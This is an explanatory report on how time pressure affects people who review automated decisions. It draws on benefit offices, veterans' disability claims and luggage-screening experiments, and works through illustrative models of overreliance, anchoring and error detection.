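# Time pressure and human review of automated decisions

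## Human review of automated decisions and the terms used to study it

In human review of automated decisions, a person checks a computer system's proposals or actions for mistakes. Benefit offices, hospitals, airlines, power plants and armed forces use this kind of review. Reviewers often have little time for the check.

In a hypothetical benefits office, a program reads each application and proposes to grant or refuse it, and a clerk approves or rejects the proposal. The clerk is the reviewer, though a person who runs equipment in real time, as in a cockpit or control room, is usually called an operator. The program is the aid, a term that also covers an alarm or a recommendation. The office expects sixty decisions in an eight-hour day, so the available time is eight minutes per decision. The required time is how long a competent reviewer needs to check one decision to a stated standard,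 here twenty minutes to read a file carefully enough to notice a mistake. Time pressure exists when the available time is shorter than the required time, or feels so to the reviewer. The feeling counts because a clerk who thinks a supervisor is watching the tally may rush a file even when there is enough time to read it.

This clerk is invented, but Polish job centres used a similar system from 2014. A program scored each unemployed person on 24 questions and assigned one of three profiles, which determined the help the person could apply for. A counsellor held the interview, entered the answers and could change the resulting profile by typing a justification. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that counsellors did so in 0.58% of cases. In one short-staffed office, which handled 60 to 70 people a day, an interview took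 about seven minutes. The advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, in *Poland*, gave lack of time as the main reason for so few changes, and fear of supervisors as another. The figure alone does not show whether counsellors deferred too much, because a program that was nearly always right would produce the same number. Counsellors also influenced the profile earlier, when they chose which box to tick for someone whose situation fitted none of them.

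In the United States, the Department of Veterans Affairs gives the staff who rate disability claims an automated summary of the evidence. It also planned a tool that would propose a rating for a human to approve, but The War Horse, a news outlet that covers the military, reported in 2026 that the department had paused it indefinitely. Blake reports in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* that Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia have invested in software that flags possible problems in food assistance cases.

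### Where the person stands in the process

People who review automated decisions have different roles. A judge who reads a risk score before ruling on parole makes the decision and uses the score as advice. A benefits clerk receives a drafted decision that needs only approval. A safety operator watches a fleet of warehouse robots on a dashboard, and the robots need no approval and keep working unless the operator steps in.

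Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, classify such positions by what happens if the person does nothing. The judge and the clerk are each a "gate", because no decision is issued without them, while the warehouse operator is a "switch", because the robots keep working anyway. The difference can be hard to see on a screen. In a well-known scale of automation, the computer acts at one level only if the human approves, and at the next level up the human has a limited time to veto before the computer acts anyway. When time is short at a gate, unapproved files pile up and the backlog creates pressure, whereas a veto window expires and the machine's choice stands without anyone having agreed to it.

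A second way to sort the positions is by how much the person can change the outcome. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) uses a route planner as its example. It classes a driver's role as trivial monitoring if the driver can only accept or refuse a single route, as an endpoint action if the driver picks one of several routes, and as involved interaction if the driver works out the destination, timing and stops together with the planner. A clerk who can only approve a file or send it back would therefore count as a trivial monitor. Baum and Laux would still call the same clerk a gate, because a person can be necessary to a decision without having much influence over it.

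Baum and Laux make the related point that a person who must click "approve" on every decision, and does so without judgement, oversees nothing. This report uses "nominal review" for a review in which someone formally approves decisions but has no real chance to change them. Review can become nominal when the reviewer has too little time or too little authority. The EU's AI Act requires effective oversight, which is meant to exclude nominal review.

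### Following the machine, rightly and wrongly

Reliance is how far a person's decisions follow the aid, whether or not the aid is right. A clerk who approves 57 of 60 proposals relies heavily on the program, which may be good or bad. Some human-factors researchers use the word more narrowly. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* (Drnec, Marathe and colleagues, 2016) defines reliance as taking an alarm's silence to mean that all is well, and compliance as acting when the alarm sounds. The wider sense of reliance includes both behaviors.

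Overreliance means following the aid when it is wrong, and researchers usually measure it as the share of the aid's errors that people accept. For example, the clerk overrelies on the program by approving a refusal that it proposed because it counted one savings account twice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines the opposite failure, under-reliance, as rejecting correct advice. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a systematic review that found under-reliance more common than overreliance, along with evidence of judges ignoring helpful bail recommendations. So we can't assume that people follow automated advice by default and that time pressure simply makes them follow it more.

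Delegation means leaving a decision, or part of a task, to the system, either by choice or by accepting its output unchecked. A clerk who passes every routine renewal unread to have time to study the new claims properly has delegated the renewals. This might be sensible when time is short if renewals are seldom wrong. Some definitions of overreliance include delegation. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) counts both adopting a wrong output and delegating where delegation is undesirable, and describes overreliance as typically unintentional. The clerk delegates the renewals intentionally, which is a reason to keep the terms separate.

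Automation bias is the tendency to let an aid's output replace one's own search for and weighing of evidence. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) traces the concept to the psychologists Mosier and Skitka. The bias leads people to overlook a problem that the system failed to flag (an error of omission) or to act on its incorrect advice (an error of commission). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes both kinds of error. The veterans' claims summaries could lead to either. The department's inspector general found in *Improvements Needed for VBA's Claims Automation Project* (2023) that the automation had missed relevant information and identified false evidence. A rater who never looks for a medical record because the summary omits it makes an error of omission, and one who relies on the false evidence makes an error of commission. The inspector general also found that, for claims about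 worsening high blood pressure, the summaries did not lessen the burden of reviewing all the relevant evidence by hand, which means the aid had not shortened the time required.

Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, describe complacency as shifting attention from an automated system to other work and so monitoring the system less often than one should, which leads to failures. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017), in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, recount the first experiment to show it. Volunteers in a simple flight simulation detected over 70% of engine faults when they watched for the faults themselves. When automation took over that job and the volunteers had to steer and manage fuel as well, they noticed far fewer of the faults that the automation missed. The drop did not appear when supervising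 the automation was their only task. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) also links complacency to manual tasks that compete with the automated one for attention. Merritt and colleagues note that moving attention this way can even be rational if the aid rarely fails.

### Overall accuracy and error detection

The error detection rate is the share of the aid's wrong outputs that the reviewer catches. It can fall while the share of correct decisions rises. Suppose six of the clerk's sixty proposals are wrong, and rejecting a wrong proposal always produces the right outcome. With time to read, the clerk catches four of the six but also overturns seven good proposals, so fifty-one decisions are correct. In a hurry, the clerk overturns hardly anything, so about fifty-four are correct.

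| Sixty files | Wrong proposals caught (of 6) | Good proposals overturned (of 54) | Overall accuracy | Error detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty minutes each | 4 | 7 | 51 of 60 (85%) | 67% |
| Eight minutes each | 1 | 1 | 54 of 60 (90%) | 17% |
| No clerk | 0 | 0 | 54 of 60 (90%) | 0% |

If *p* is the share of the aid's outputs that are right, *d* is the error detection rate and *f* is the share of right outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes, overall accuracy is *p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*d*. When the aid is right 90% of the time, a fall of one percentage point in *f* offsets a fall of nine points in *d*. When it is right 99% of the time, the same fall in *f* offsets a fall of 99 points in *d*. Overall accuracy therefore becomes a weaker indicator of whether anyone is checking the aid's outputs as the aid becomes more reliable.

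Which figure matters more depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If every wrong decision does equal harm, the hurried clerk does better than the careful one, and a defender of the daily target can fairly point to the seven people whom the careful clerk wronged. But the hurried clerk also does no better than having no reviewer at all, and five people now have a faulty decision that a human approved. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) concludes that tests must measure how well people catch errors together with how well they leave correct output alone.

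Few offices collect both numbers. At the Department of Veterans Affairs, specialists re-examine three to five randomly chosen claims from each rater every month. The War Horse reported about 94% accuracy on individual medical issues, below the 98% target. That figure measures overall accuracy, not how often raters catch a faulty summary. A tester can measure how often they do by placing known mistakes, called seeded errors, in the reviewer's queue.

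### Where the shortage of time comes from

A hard deadline is a time, fixed by a rule or a setting, when a decision goes ahead, as with the veto window. Whoever set the deadline can move it.

More often, reviewers have no set time limit per case, and the time they can spend on each one depends on their caseload. The American Federation of Government Employees, the union that represents the veterans' claims staff, gives a simplified example in its *Statement for the Record* (2026). A quota of eight claims in an eight-hour day allows an hour per claim. If the computer system fails for an hour, managers should cut the quota to seven, but the union says they do so inconsistently. When they don't, staff have to process eight claims in seven hours, or about 52 minutes each.

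In *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper on industrial control rooms, Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist at University College London, distinguishes failures that unfold within seconds from processes that an operator can leave for several minutes while working out what is wrong. Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response to very fast failures, and argued that a plant should not be built if such a response was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable. Operators can also need more time than is apparent, because they have to understand the current state of the process before they act. Those who controlled a plant by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone called in by an alarm has not had that time to prepare.

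Time pressure usually occurs alongside workload, fatigue or stress, and is easily confused with them. Workload is the amount of effort a job demands, so a thousand-page file is heavy work even for a rater who has all week. Fatigue builds up over hours, and a longer deadline will not help an exhausted reviewer much. In 2025 the veterans' department raised mandatory overtime from 20 to 25 hours a month, which adds time for claims but may well also tire raters. Stress can come from a supervisor as easily as from a deadline. In their list of the ways human review fails, Chiodo and colleagues class insufficient reaction time as a fault of the process, and fatigue, stress and overload as faults on the human side.

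These conditions also do not all affect people in the same way. Bainbridge cites research showing that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it, so people miss things even when they have plenty of time. Bainbridge also quotes a 1972 study in which people let the computer do most of the assigning when loads were light and overrode it much more often when loads were heavy. An experiment that shortens the deadline and adds a second task at the same time therefore cannot show which change affected people's behaviour.

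### Bainbridge's irony

Bainbridge also identified a problem that better staffing cannot solve. A company installs automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to monitor whether it is working. If rules can fully specify the decisions, a computer makes them faster, takes more factors into account and applies more exact criteria. No human can check in real time that it is following those rules, so the operator can only judge at a more general level whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge called this monitoring "an impossible task". If the company brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is also unclear which answer to accept when the two disagree. The proposed solution, where people must monitor the details, is for the computer to decide by methods and at a rate that they can follow, even when that is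 technically less efficient.

The argument applies only partly to a benefits office. A file does not change while the clerk reads it, and recognising a mistake can be easier than producing a correct decision. A clerk may spot the twice-counted savings account in a minute without being able to outperform the program over a year. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates Bainbridge's point but adds "or cheaper" to the claim that the machine does the job more reliably. The addition matters a good deal for offices, because where the machine was meant to save staff time, a thorough check uses up that time. Bainbridge mentions a study in which computer help made performance worse because the operator still made the decisions and also had to check the computer.

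Bainbridge ended by observing that people can be impressive problem solvers without time pressure and are less effective under it. This observation does not establish whether limited time causes people to defer to the machine or simply makes their own decisions worse. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites experiments that give conflicting evidence on this question. Bainbridge's observation also does not establish how much time is enough. A time condition would state how much time a reviewer must have before the review counts as meaningful human participation. It would have to make sense for checking a photograph, deciding a benefit claim and approving a military strike.

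## How a short deadline pushes a reviewer toward the machine's answer

People usually do a task less accurately when they have less time for it. Psychologists call this the speed-accuracy tradeoff, and Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, note that it usually appears in visual search, including the search of X-ray images for weapons. The tradeoff alone does not explain why a hurried reviewer would repeat the machine's mistakes in particular, because a reviewer who became careless would overturn more of the machine's correct answers as well as miss more of its wrong ones. Time pressure favours the machine only if the way people save time makes them more likely to accept its answer.

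### Working faster, reading less, deciding more simply

In a poster for the Society for Judgment and Decision Making, Benson, Groth and Beach reported that the time pressure people feel follows the ratio of required time to available time, plus a term for the importance of the task. A clerk who needs twenty minutes to review a file but has only eight has a ratio of 2.5. Only the office can give the clerk more time, but the clerk can lower the ratio by settling for a quicker check.

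One way to decide faster is to switch to a simpler rule. *A Componential Analysis of Cognitive Effort in Choice* (Bettman, Johnson and Payne, 1988) gives an example with four job candidates rated on leadership, creativity and experience, with leadership counting most. The thorough rule is to multiply each rating by the weight of its criterion, add up the products for each candidate and pick the highest total. That takes 24 readings, 12 multiplications, eight additions and three comparisons. A simpler rule is to pick whoever scores highest on the most important criterion, which takes seven readings and five comparisons. Both rules lead to candidate C. But if C's creativity rating were 1 instead of 6, the simpler rule would still lead to C, who would then rank third of the four under the thorough rule. Bettman and colleagues trained volunteers to use six such rules and found that a weighted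 count of these mental steps predicted well how long each decision took.

In *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986) used a computer to apply ten decision rules to randomly generated choices, sometimes with a limit of 50 steps. The thorough rule needed about 400 steps for the largest problems. On a scale where 0 is random choice and 1 is the thorough rule with unlimited time, its accuracy fell to about 0.2 in one setting under the tightest limit. The accuracy of a rule that discards options one criterion at a time, starting with the most important criterion, fell only from 0.69 to 0.56. If the thorough rule is interrupted, it has covered a few options in detail and the others not at all, whereas the discarding rule starts with a quick look at all of them. Switching to a simpler rule can therefore be a sensible response to a deadline.

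Payne and colleagues then gave the same problem to sixteen students at Duke University, who chose among sets of four gambles, each with four possible payoffs. Boxes on the screen hid the payoffs and probabilities until the student moved the mouse over them, which let the computer record what each student looked at and for how long. On half the problems the students had only 15 seconds, and they opened an average of 16.7 boxes instead of 35.0 and spent 0.49 seconds on each instead of 0.67. They also gave slightly more of their time to the most likely outcome and moved slightly toward comparing all four gambles on one outcome at a time, in line with the simulation. Their accuracy, on much the same scale, fell from 0.62 to 0.48. Almost all of that loss came in the first half of the session, and by the second half the students did about as well with the time limit as without it.

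Ten other students had 25 seconds. They worked faster and focused a little more on the most likely outcome, but did not change their decision rule. Payne and colleagues suggest that people first speed up, then ignore some information, and change their rule only when the first two steps are not enough. The evidence for this order is weak because it comes from comparing two small groups, and even the group with 15 seconds changed its rule only slightly.

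Maule and Summers (2016), in *The effects of time pressure on managerial decision making*, review later work and add two more responses. Some people ignore the deadline (in one experiment a single subgroup gave all the late answers), and others fall back on habit. Early experiments found that hurried people concentrate on negative information, but Svenson, Edland and Slovic found that they concentrate on positive information. Maule and Summers reconcile these findings by arguing that people keep whatever information matters most for the decision at hand. If they are right, an office influences what its hurried clerks skip. Where supervisors worry mainly about fraud, a clerk with eight minutes may look for signs of fraud and miss evidence that a refusal is mistaken.

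None of these choice experiments gave people an automated aid. An aid offers a shortcut that the students choosing gambles did not have, because its proposal takes a second to read and may well be the best single clue to the right decision. By the logic of the simulation, a hurried reviewer should look at the proposal first, and may have no time for a second clue. "Approve unless something looks wrong" is then about the simplest rule available, and following it becomes a habit after several hundred good proposals.

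Rieger and colleagues describe a standard model of visual search in which a person examines items one at a time and stops on finding the target. A screener who finds a knife can stop at once, but has to search the whole bag to conclude that there isn't one. Similarly, a clerk who finds a mistake on page three of a file can stop there, but has to read every page to rule mistakes out. A clerk who runs out of time halfway through without finding a mistake approves the file, just as a clerk who had read all of a sound file would.

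### Anchoring on the first answer

A reviewer usually sees the aid's answer before forming one, and people's estimates are pulled toward the first value they see, an effect called anchoring. *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment* (Lieder, Griffiths and Huys, 2018) describes the best-known demonstration. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of volunteers and asked whether the number of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel. They then asked for an exact figure. The volunteers' estimates were too low after a low spin and too high after a high one, although the wheel had nothing to do with the question.

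One explanation is that people adjust away from the anchor but stop too soon. *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation on Anchoring and Adjustment* (Simmons et al., 2010) describes the process as a loop: a person asks whether the current value is good enough, moves away from it if it isn't, and asks again. Most people find a wide range of values plausible, so they stop at the edge of the range nearest to where they began. Suppose a program proposes that a claimant repay $2,000, and the clerk would find anything between $900 and $1,500 believable. The clerk would stop at $1,500 when working down from $2,000, but at $900 when working up from $400.

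Each adjustment to an initial guess takes time, so people should make fewer adjustments when delay is penalized. Lieder and colleagues tested this by having volunteers study a bus's past departures and predict when a commuter would leave. In some rounds, volunteers lost 30 points for every second they took. Their predictions moved 50.7% of the way from their apparent starting point to the correct answer without the time penalty, but only 31.0% with it. In a second experiment, which supplied the starting point by first asking whether the commuter would leave before or after a given time, the figure fell from 37.2% to 28.2%. Penalizing errors made people adjust further. Lieder and colleagues conclude that stopping early may be reasonable if the time needed for another adjustment would outweigh the error it removes.

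Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) argue in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* that an AI recommendation is a kind of anchor, and that rushed people stop adjusting away from it sooner. Their experiments with logic puzzles partly supported this.

One objection is that an aid's proposal may be the wrong kind of anchor. *Are adjustments insufficient?* (2004) reports that people adjust from starting points they produce themselves and know to be wrong, but not from uncertain ones that someone else provides. Simmons et al. reply that the difference is not fundamental, and that adjustment from a provided anchor is harder to detect because people may not know which direction to adjust.

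The other, more damaging objection comes from Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025). In *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, they ran four studies with 898 participants and found no stronger anchoring when people had less time. In one, people estimated the lengths of rivers after a hint that was about double or half the true figure. Estimates after high hints averaged over 1,500 kilometres longer than those after low hints, and a two-minute limit on the whole task did not significantly change that difference. In another, people with a seven-second limit answered in 4.2 seconds on average, against 9.9 seconds for people without one, and the anchors affected both groups to a similar degree. The evidence is weaker because people in the river study did not report feeling more hurried under the limit, and because two of the four designs produced little or no anchoring for time pressure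 to strengthen. But the studies were preregistered, unlike the earlier tests, and Röseler and colleagues also point out that the bus task differs a lot from an ordinary anchoring experiment.

Given these results, it is hard to maintain that an anchor influences people more when they are in a hurry, but the results are less informative about reviewers who have a file to read. Someone guessing the length of the Volga can only rely on memory, so another ten seconds may not help, whereas a clerk with another ten minutes can read the bank statements. A deadline therefore more likely leaves the first answer's influence on reviewers unchanged but reduces the evidence they gather to weigh against it.

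### A worked example of the head start

The drift diffusion model, a standard mathematical account of quick choices between two options, can quantify this idea. The numbers below illustrate the mechanism and are not data about real reviewers.

A clerk deciding whether an applicant is eligible keeps a running mental total that starts at zero. Evidence of eligibility raises the total and evidence against lowers it. On average, the total drifts toward the correct answer at rate *v*. Random noise, with a variance of 1 per unit of time, also moves it up and down, because some documents are misleading and the clerk misreads others. The clerk decides when the total reaches one of two bounds, +*a* or −*a*. A high bound means the clerk wants a lot of evidence before deciding.

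In this model, a total of *x* means that the odds in favour of eligibility are exp(2*vx*) to 1. A clerk who stops at *a* has therefore stopped at odds of exp(2*va*) to 1, which gives

accuracy = 1 / (1 + exp(−2*va*)).

The mean time follows from the drift. The average final total equals the drift rate multiplied by the average time, and working this through gives

mean time = (*a*/*v*) · tanh(*va*).

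Let *v* be 0.5. A careful clerk with a bound of 2 is right 88% of the time and takes 3.0 time units on average. A rushed clerk with a bound of 1 is right 73% of the time and takes 0.9. The two have the same ability and the same documents, so this speed-accuracy tradeoff comes only from how much evidence they wait for.

Now the clerk sees the aid's proposal before starting, and the total begins 0.5 closer to the bound for that answer. If *s* is the starting point, counted as positive when it is on the correct side, the chance of a correct decision becomes

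[1 − exp(−2*v*(*a* + *s*))] / [1 − exp(−4*va*)].

When the aid is wrong, *s* is −0.5. This head start raises the careful clerk's chance of accepting the wrong answer from 12% to 21%, and the rushed clerk's from 27% to 54%. The head start is the same size for both, but it covers a quarter of the careful clerk's distance to the bound and half of the rushed clerk's.

The table assumes an aid that is right 90% of the time. For a clerk without the aid, "wrong answers accepted" means cases where the clerk makes the same mistake as the aid.

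| | Mean time | Wrong answers accepted | Errors caught | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful clerk, no aid | 3.0 | 12% | 88% | 88% |
| Careful clerk with aid | 2.6 | 21% | 79% | 92% |
| Rushed clerk, no aid | 0.9 | 27% | 73% | 73% |
| Rushed clerk with aid | 0.6 | 54% | 46% | 85% |
| Aid alone | 0 | 100% | 0% | 90% |

Seeing the aid's answer raises the rushed clerk's overall accuracy from 73% to 85%, but the clerk then catches only 46% of the aid's errors, down from 73%. The aid alone would score 90%, so the rushed clerk's review makes the results worse, though a manager who counts only correct decisions would call the rise to 85% a success. The careful clerk with the aid scores 92%, better than either the clerk or the aid alone.

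The size of these effects depends on the head start. If it were 0.2 instead of 0.5, the rushed clerk would accept 36% of wrong answers. The model also assumes that people read the evidence equally well after seeing the proposal. Automation bias would slow the drift toward the right answer, so the clerk would accept more wrong answers.

With the head start, the model predicts that the rushed clerk takes 0.5 time units on average to agree with the aid and 1.2 to disagree, a difference researchers can test for. McGuire and Bernkopf (2023), in *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions With Automation*, found a similar pattern. Eighty people at the US Naval Postgraduate School, most of them on active duty, predicted the next number in a sequence, saw an AI partner's answer and then made a final choice. When the two answers differed, people took longer to keep their own than to adopt the AI's,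 though not in every condition. This fits a head start, but people may also just think harder before they reject advice. The experiment put some participants under stress with no time limit, and stress did not increase their reliance overall. That is weak evidence that if deadlines do increase reliance, the shortage of time matters more than the stress that comes with it.

### The case for letting the machine decide

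If the aid alone beats the rushed clerk, the clerk has a reason to follow it every time. Suppose that the accuracy of a reviewer without an aid grows with the time *t* in seconds, as

*h*(*t*) = 0.5 + 0.48(1 − exp(−*t*/10)).

On this curve, which is also invented, the reviewer's accuracy starts at 50%, reaches 69% after five seconds, 80% after ten and 96% after thirty, and never exceeds 98%. It crosses 90% at about 18 seconds, when exp(−*t*/10) equals one sixth. With less time than that, an aid that is right 90% of the time is more accurate than the reviewer, and a reviewer who wants to be right as often as possible should follow it. If the aid is right 95% of the time, the reviewer needs about 28 seconds to match it. If it is right more than 98% of the time, the reviewer cannot match it even with unlimited time.

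Reviewers who delegate in this way aren't necessarily lazy or too trusting. Swaroop and colleagues point out that following a correct recommendation saves time that people such as emergency doctors badly need. *When time is money* describes experiments in which people lost out by delaying, as a clerk with a queue does. In that setting, people who aimed to choose accurately had a lower expected payoff than people who aimed to save effort.

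The drift diffusion example leads to the same conclusion. A head start of 0.5 corresponds to odds of about 1.6 to 1, so the clerk treats the aid as if it were right 62% of the time. A careful clerk who knew the aid was right 90% of the time would start at about 2.2. That is past the careful clerk's bound of 2, so the clerk would be sure enough to approve before opening the file.

### Where the case for delegation fails

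The crossover calculation assumes that the reviewer and the machine each decide alone, that the accuracy of both is known, and that every mistake is equally bad. Few real reviews meet all of those conditions.

Mistakes usually differ in how much harm they do. Suppose a luggage-screening aid is wrong on 100 of 1,000 test bags, with 60 missed weapons and 40 false alarms. A screener with ten seconds per bag is wrong on 200 of them, with 20 missed weapons and 180 false alarms. If a missed weapon does as much harm as five false alarms, the aid's mistakes do 340 units of harm and the screener's do 280. The screener, though less accurate, is the better choice whenever a missed weapon does more than three and a half times as much harm as a false alarm.

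The aid and the reviewer may also go wrong on different cases. If the aid is right 90% of the time, the reviewer 80%, and their mistakes are unrelated, the aid is still right in 69% of their disagreements over a yes-or-no question, so disagreement alone does not justify overruling it. Reviewers gain by knowing where the aid is weak. Suppose a reviewer has 1,000 cases and an average of ten seconds for each, and half of the aid's 100 errors fall among 100 cases that the reviewer can recognise as difficult. The reviewer could approve the other 900 unread and spend 100 seconds on each difficult case. On the curve above, about 95% of all decisions would then be correct, compared with 90% for following the aid throughout and 80% for judging every case without it. This assumes that people judge the difficult cases as well as the rest. If those cases are difficult for everyone, most of the gain disappears.

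Often nobody knows how accurate the aid is on the cases in front of the reviewer. On this curve, the reviewer becomes more accurate than an 80% accurate aid after about ten seconds, and more accurate than a 95% accurate aid after 28. A reviewer who has twenty seconds and doesn't know the aid's accuracy therefore can't tell whether their own judgment or the aid's is more likely to be right. Rieger and colleagues found that an aid with 85% accuracy made their luggage screeners perform worse overall, because it was only moderately reliable. Delegating decisions to the aid also keeps reviewers from finding out how accurate it is. McGuire and Bernkopf told participants that both of their AI partners were about 90% reliable, when one was right only 60% of the time. The participants could learn from the results as they went along, and they followed the weaker partner less. A clerk who approves everything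 unread gets no such feedback, except perhaps months later from an appeal.

Finally, a reviewer may be there for some reason other than accuracy. If an applicant is entitled to a decision from someone who has considered the case and can explain it, a clerk who follows the program after four seconds has not provided one, even when the program is right. A defender of delegation can answer that applicants are better served by a program that is 90% accurate than by a clerk who is 80% accurate. That is a serious argument for automating the decision openly and giving people a way to contest it, but it does not justify presenting the decision as the clerk's own.

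### When an unanswered case goes to the system

Many systems need a rule for when time runs out before the reviewer decides. If the rule is that the machine's answer stands, the reviewer delegates the decision by default, without any change in what they think. A veto window is the clearest example.

In the drift diffusion example, the careful clerk has a bound of 2 and no head start, so the aid's answer doesn't influence the clerk's judgement. When the proposal takes effect after two time units, the clerk is still undecided in 59% of cases. The clerk catches 36% of the aid's errors, compared with 88% when there is no deadline. Overall accuracy rises slightly, from 88% to 89%, because most of the proposals that take effect while the clerk is undecided are right.

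A clerk who is running out of time might lower the bound to 1 and so decide on less evidence. Only 9% of cases would then be left to the default, and the clerk would catch 67% of the aid's errors. But the clerk would also overturn about a quarter of the good proposals, and overall accuracy would drop to 75%. So a lower standard of evidence can catch more of the aid's errors under a veto window, whereas it catches fewer when the clerk decides how long to take. The window also most affects reviewers who want the most evidence, since they leave the most cases unfinished.

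The default answer when time runs out can differ from the aid's answer. In the luggage experiment, Rieger and colleagues gave people five or ten seconds per bag and told them that no answer counted as "no threat", so even a bag that the aid had marked as dangerous passed if the screener ran out of time. An airport could instead send every unanswered bag to a hand search. That would catch more weapons, but the longer queue would put more pressure on the next screener.

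The choice of default is harder when waiting also does harm. With what Baum and Laux call a gate, nothing happens without the clerk's approval. No benefit claim goes through by default, but the delay still harms an applicant who needs the money for rent. Whichever default an office picks, its records need to separate cases that a person approved from cases that timed out. Otherwise the 59% that the careful clerk never finished will count as reviewed.

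## Experiments with operators who monitor and search

In most experiments on deadlines and reliance, people search images for something dangerous while an automated aid indicates whether it is there. Each image has a known right answer, and the researchers control how long people have and how often the aid is wrong. Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009), in *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, had participants look for targets in a simulated drone mission and varied both the time available and the aid's reliability. People under time pressure depended on the aid more than people who had time to evaluate its recommendations. Their overall performance improved if the aid was highly reliable and suffered if it was not. A 2008 conference paper from the same group, *Automation dependency and performance gains under time pressure*, had also linked deadlines to greater dependence.

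Tunstall and Rice (2013) explain the improvement in *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* by citing an experiment by Rice and Keller. Given enough time, people with a highly reliable aid tended to ignore its recommendations and did worse than the aid alone. Under time pressure, they tended to follow them and did as well as the aid or better.

The hurried benefits clerk became more accurate in the same way, by overturning fewer good proposals, but also caught fewer wrong ones. Rice and colleagues suggested that time pressure might stop people from relying too little on very reliable aids. That could help if the only goal is to get more images right, but it is a poor choice if the operator is there to catch the aid's errors.

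The same group found that the habit can persist after the time pressure ends. In *Retention of a time pressure heuristic in a target identification task* (2010), 72 students at New Mexico State University worked through two sessions with an aid that was right 95% of the time. Those who were rushed in the first session did just as well in the second whether or not they were rushed again. They had learned that complying with the aid worked, which was reasonable given its reliability, and they kept complying when they had more time to overrule it. An office that lifts a deadline therefore can't assume its reviewers will start checking again.

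### Luggage screening with five or ten seconds per bag

Rieger and colleagues at the Technical University of Berlin tested for the same increase in dependence and did not find it. Their 45 participants, all novices, had either five or ten seconds to search each X-ray image of luggage for a gun or a knife. The image turned grey after a fifth of a second, and participants had to uncover it piece by piece by moving a small window with the mouse, which let the computer record how much of each bag they inspected. Each person judged 240 images, half of which contained a weapon. For half of the images, they had an aid that gave a green or red signal before the image appeared. In every 60 images, the aid gave eight false alarms and missed one weapon.

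People given five seconds were right 83.7% of the time, compared with 90.4% for those given ten. Missed weapons accounted for most of the difference. The miss rate was 9.4 percentage points higher in the five-second group, and the false alarm rate was 4.0 points higher. People did slightly worse with the aid (86.3%) than without it (88.3%), and time pressure did not significantly change the aid's effect.

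The mouse recordings give a better idea of what hurried people skipped. They uncovered less of a bag with no weapon before giving up, even though they moved the window faster. People also stopped searching these bags earlier when they had the aid, which is a form of reliance, but this effect did not differ significantly between the two groups. The researchers had placed 70% of the weapons in the same quarter of the image, and the deadline did most harm in the other three quarters, where people did not expect to find anything. Hurried people were 4.8 points more accurate when the weapon was in the usual quarter than when it was elsewhere, whereas people with ten seconds did equally well in both cases.

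These results are only weak evidence about overreliance. Rieger and colleagues judged dependence from overall accuracy, response times and how much people searched, and did not report how often people accepted the aid's wrong answers. The aid missed only two weapons per participant, both near the end of a block of images, so the experiment could not reliably measure how often people caught these misses.

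### Separating what people can see from what they report

Accuracy depends on how well a screener can tell a dangerous bag from a harmless one, and also on how suspicious the screener has to be before reporting a weapon. Signal detection theory separates the two. It assumes that every bag arouses some level of suspicion, which is higher on average when there is a weapon inside, and that the screener says "threat" whenever the suspicion exceeds a cut-off called the criterion. Let *H* be the share of weapons that the screener reports and *F* the share of harmless bags that the screener wrongly reports. The function *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.9) is 1.28. Then

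sensitivity *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

criterion *c* = −[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)] / 2.

A screener who says "threat" for 90% of bags with weapons and 10% of harmless bags has a sensitivity of 2.56 and a criterion of 0. If the screener becomes more reluctant to say "threat", raising the criterion to 0.5, those rates fall to 78% and 4%. When half the bags contain weapons, accuracy drops from 90% to 87%, although the screener can tell the bags apart as well as before.

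In the Berlin experiment, both measures changed. Sensitivity, calculated with a slightly different formula, was 2.81 with ten seconds and 1.96 with five. The criterion was −0.24 with ten seconds and −0.05 with five, so hurried people needed more evidence before they reported a weapon. Some of the change in the criterion may come from the rules of the experiment. Running out of time counted as answering "no threat", so a screener who was about to report a knife when time ran out would seem more reluctant to report weapons than they were.

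Researchers can also use the criterion to measure reliance. Someone who trusts the aid needs less evidence to report a weapon after a red signal and more after a green one, so the gap between the two criteria measures how strongly the aid influences the person. In 60 bags, the Berlin aid gave a red signal for 29 bags with weapons and eight without, and a green signal for 22 bags without weapons and one with. A screener with a sensitivity (*d′*) of 2 would be right 84% of the time alone. If the screener's mistakes were unrelated to the aid's, the screener would get the most bags right by setting the criterion at the natural logarithm of the odds against a weapon after each signal, divided by *d′*. That is −0.64 after a red signal and 1.55 after a green one, a gap of about 2.2.

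With those criteria the screener is right 91% of the time, more often than either the screener or the aid alone. But the screener catches only 64% of the aid's false alarms and 29% of the weapons it misses. So if every mistake counts the same, a screener who uses the aid as well as possible will let through most of the weapons the aid misses.

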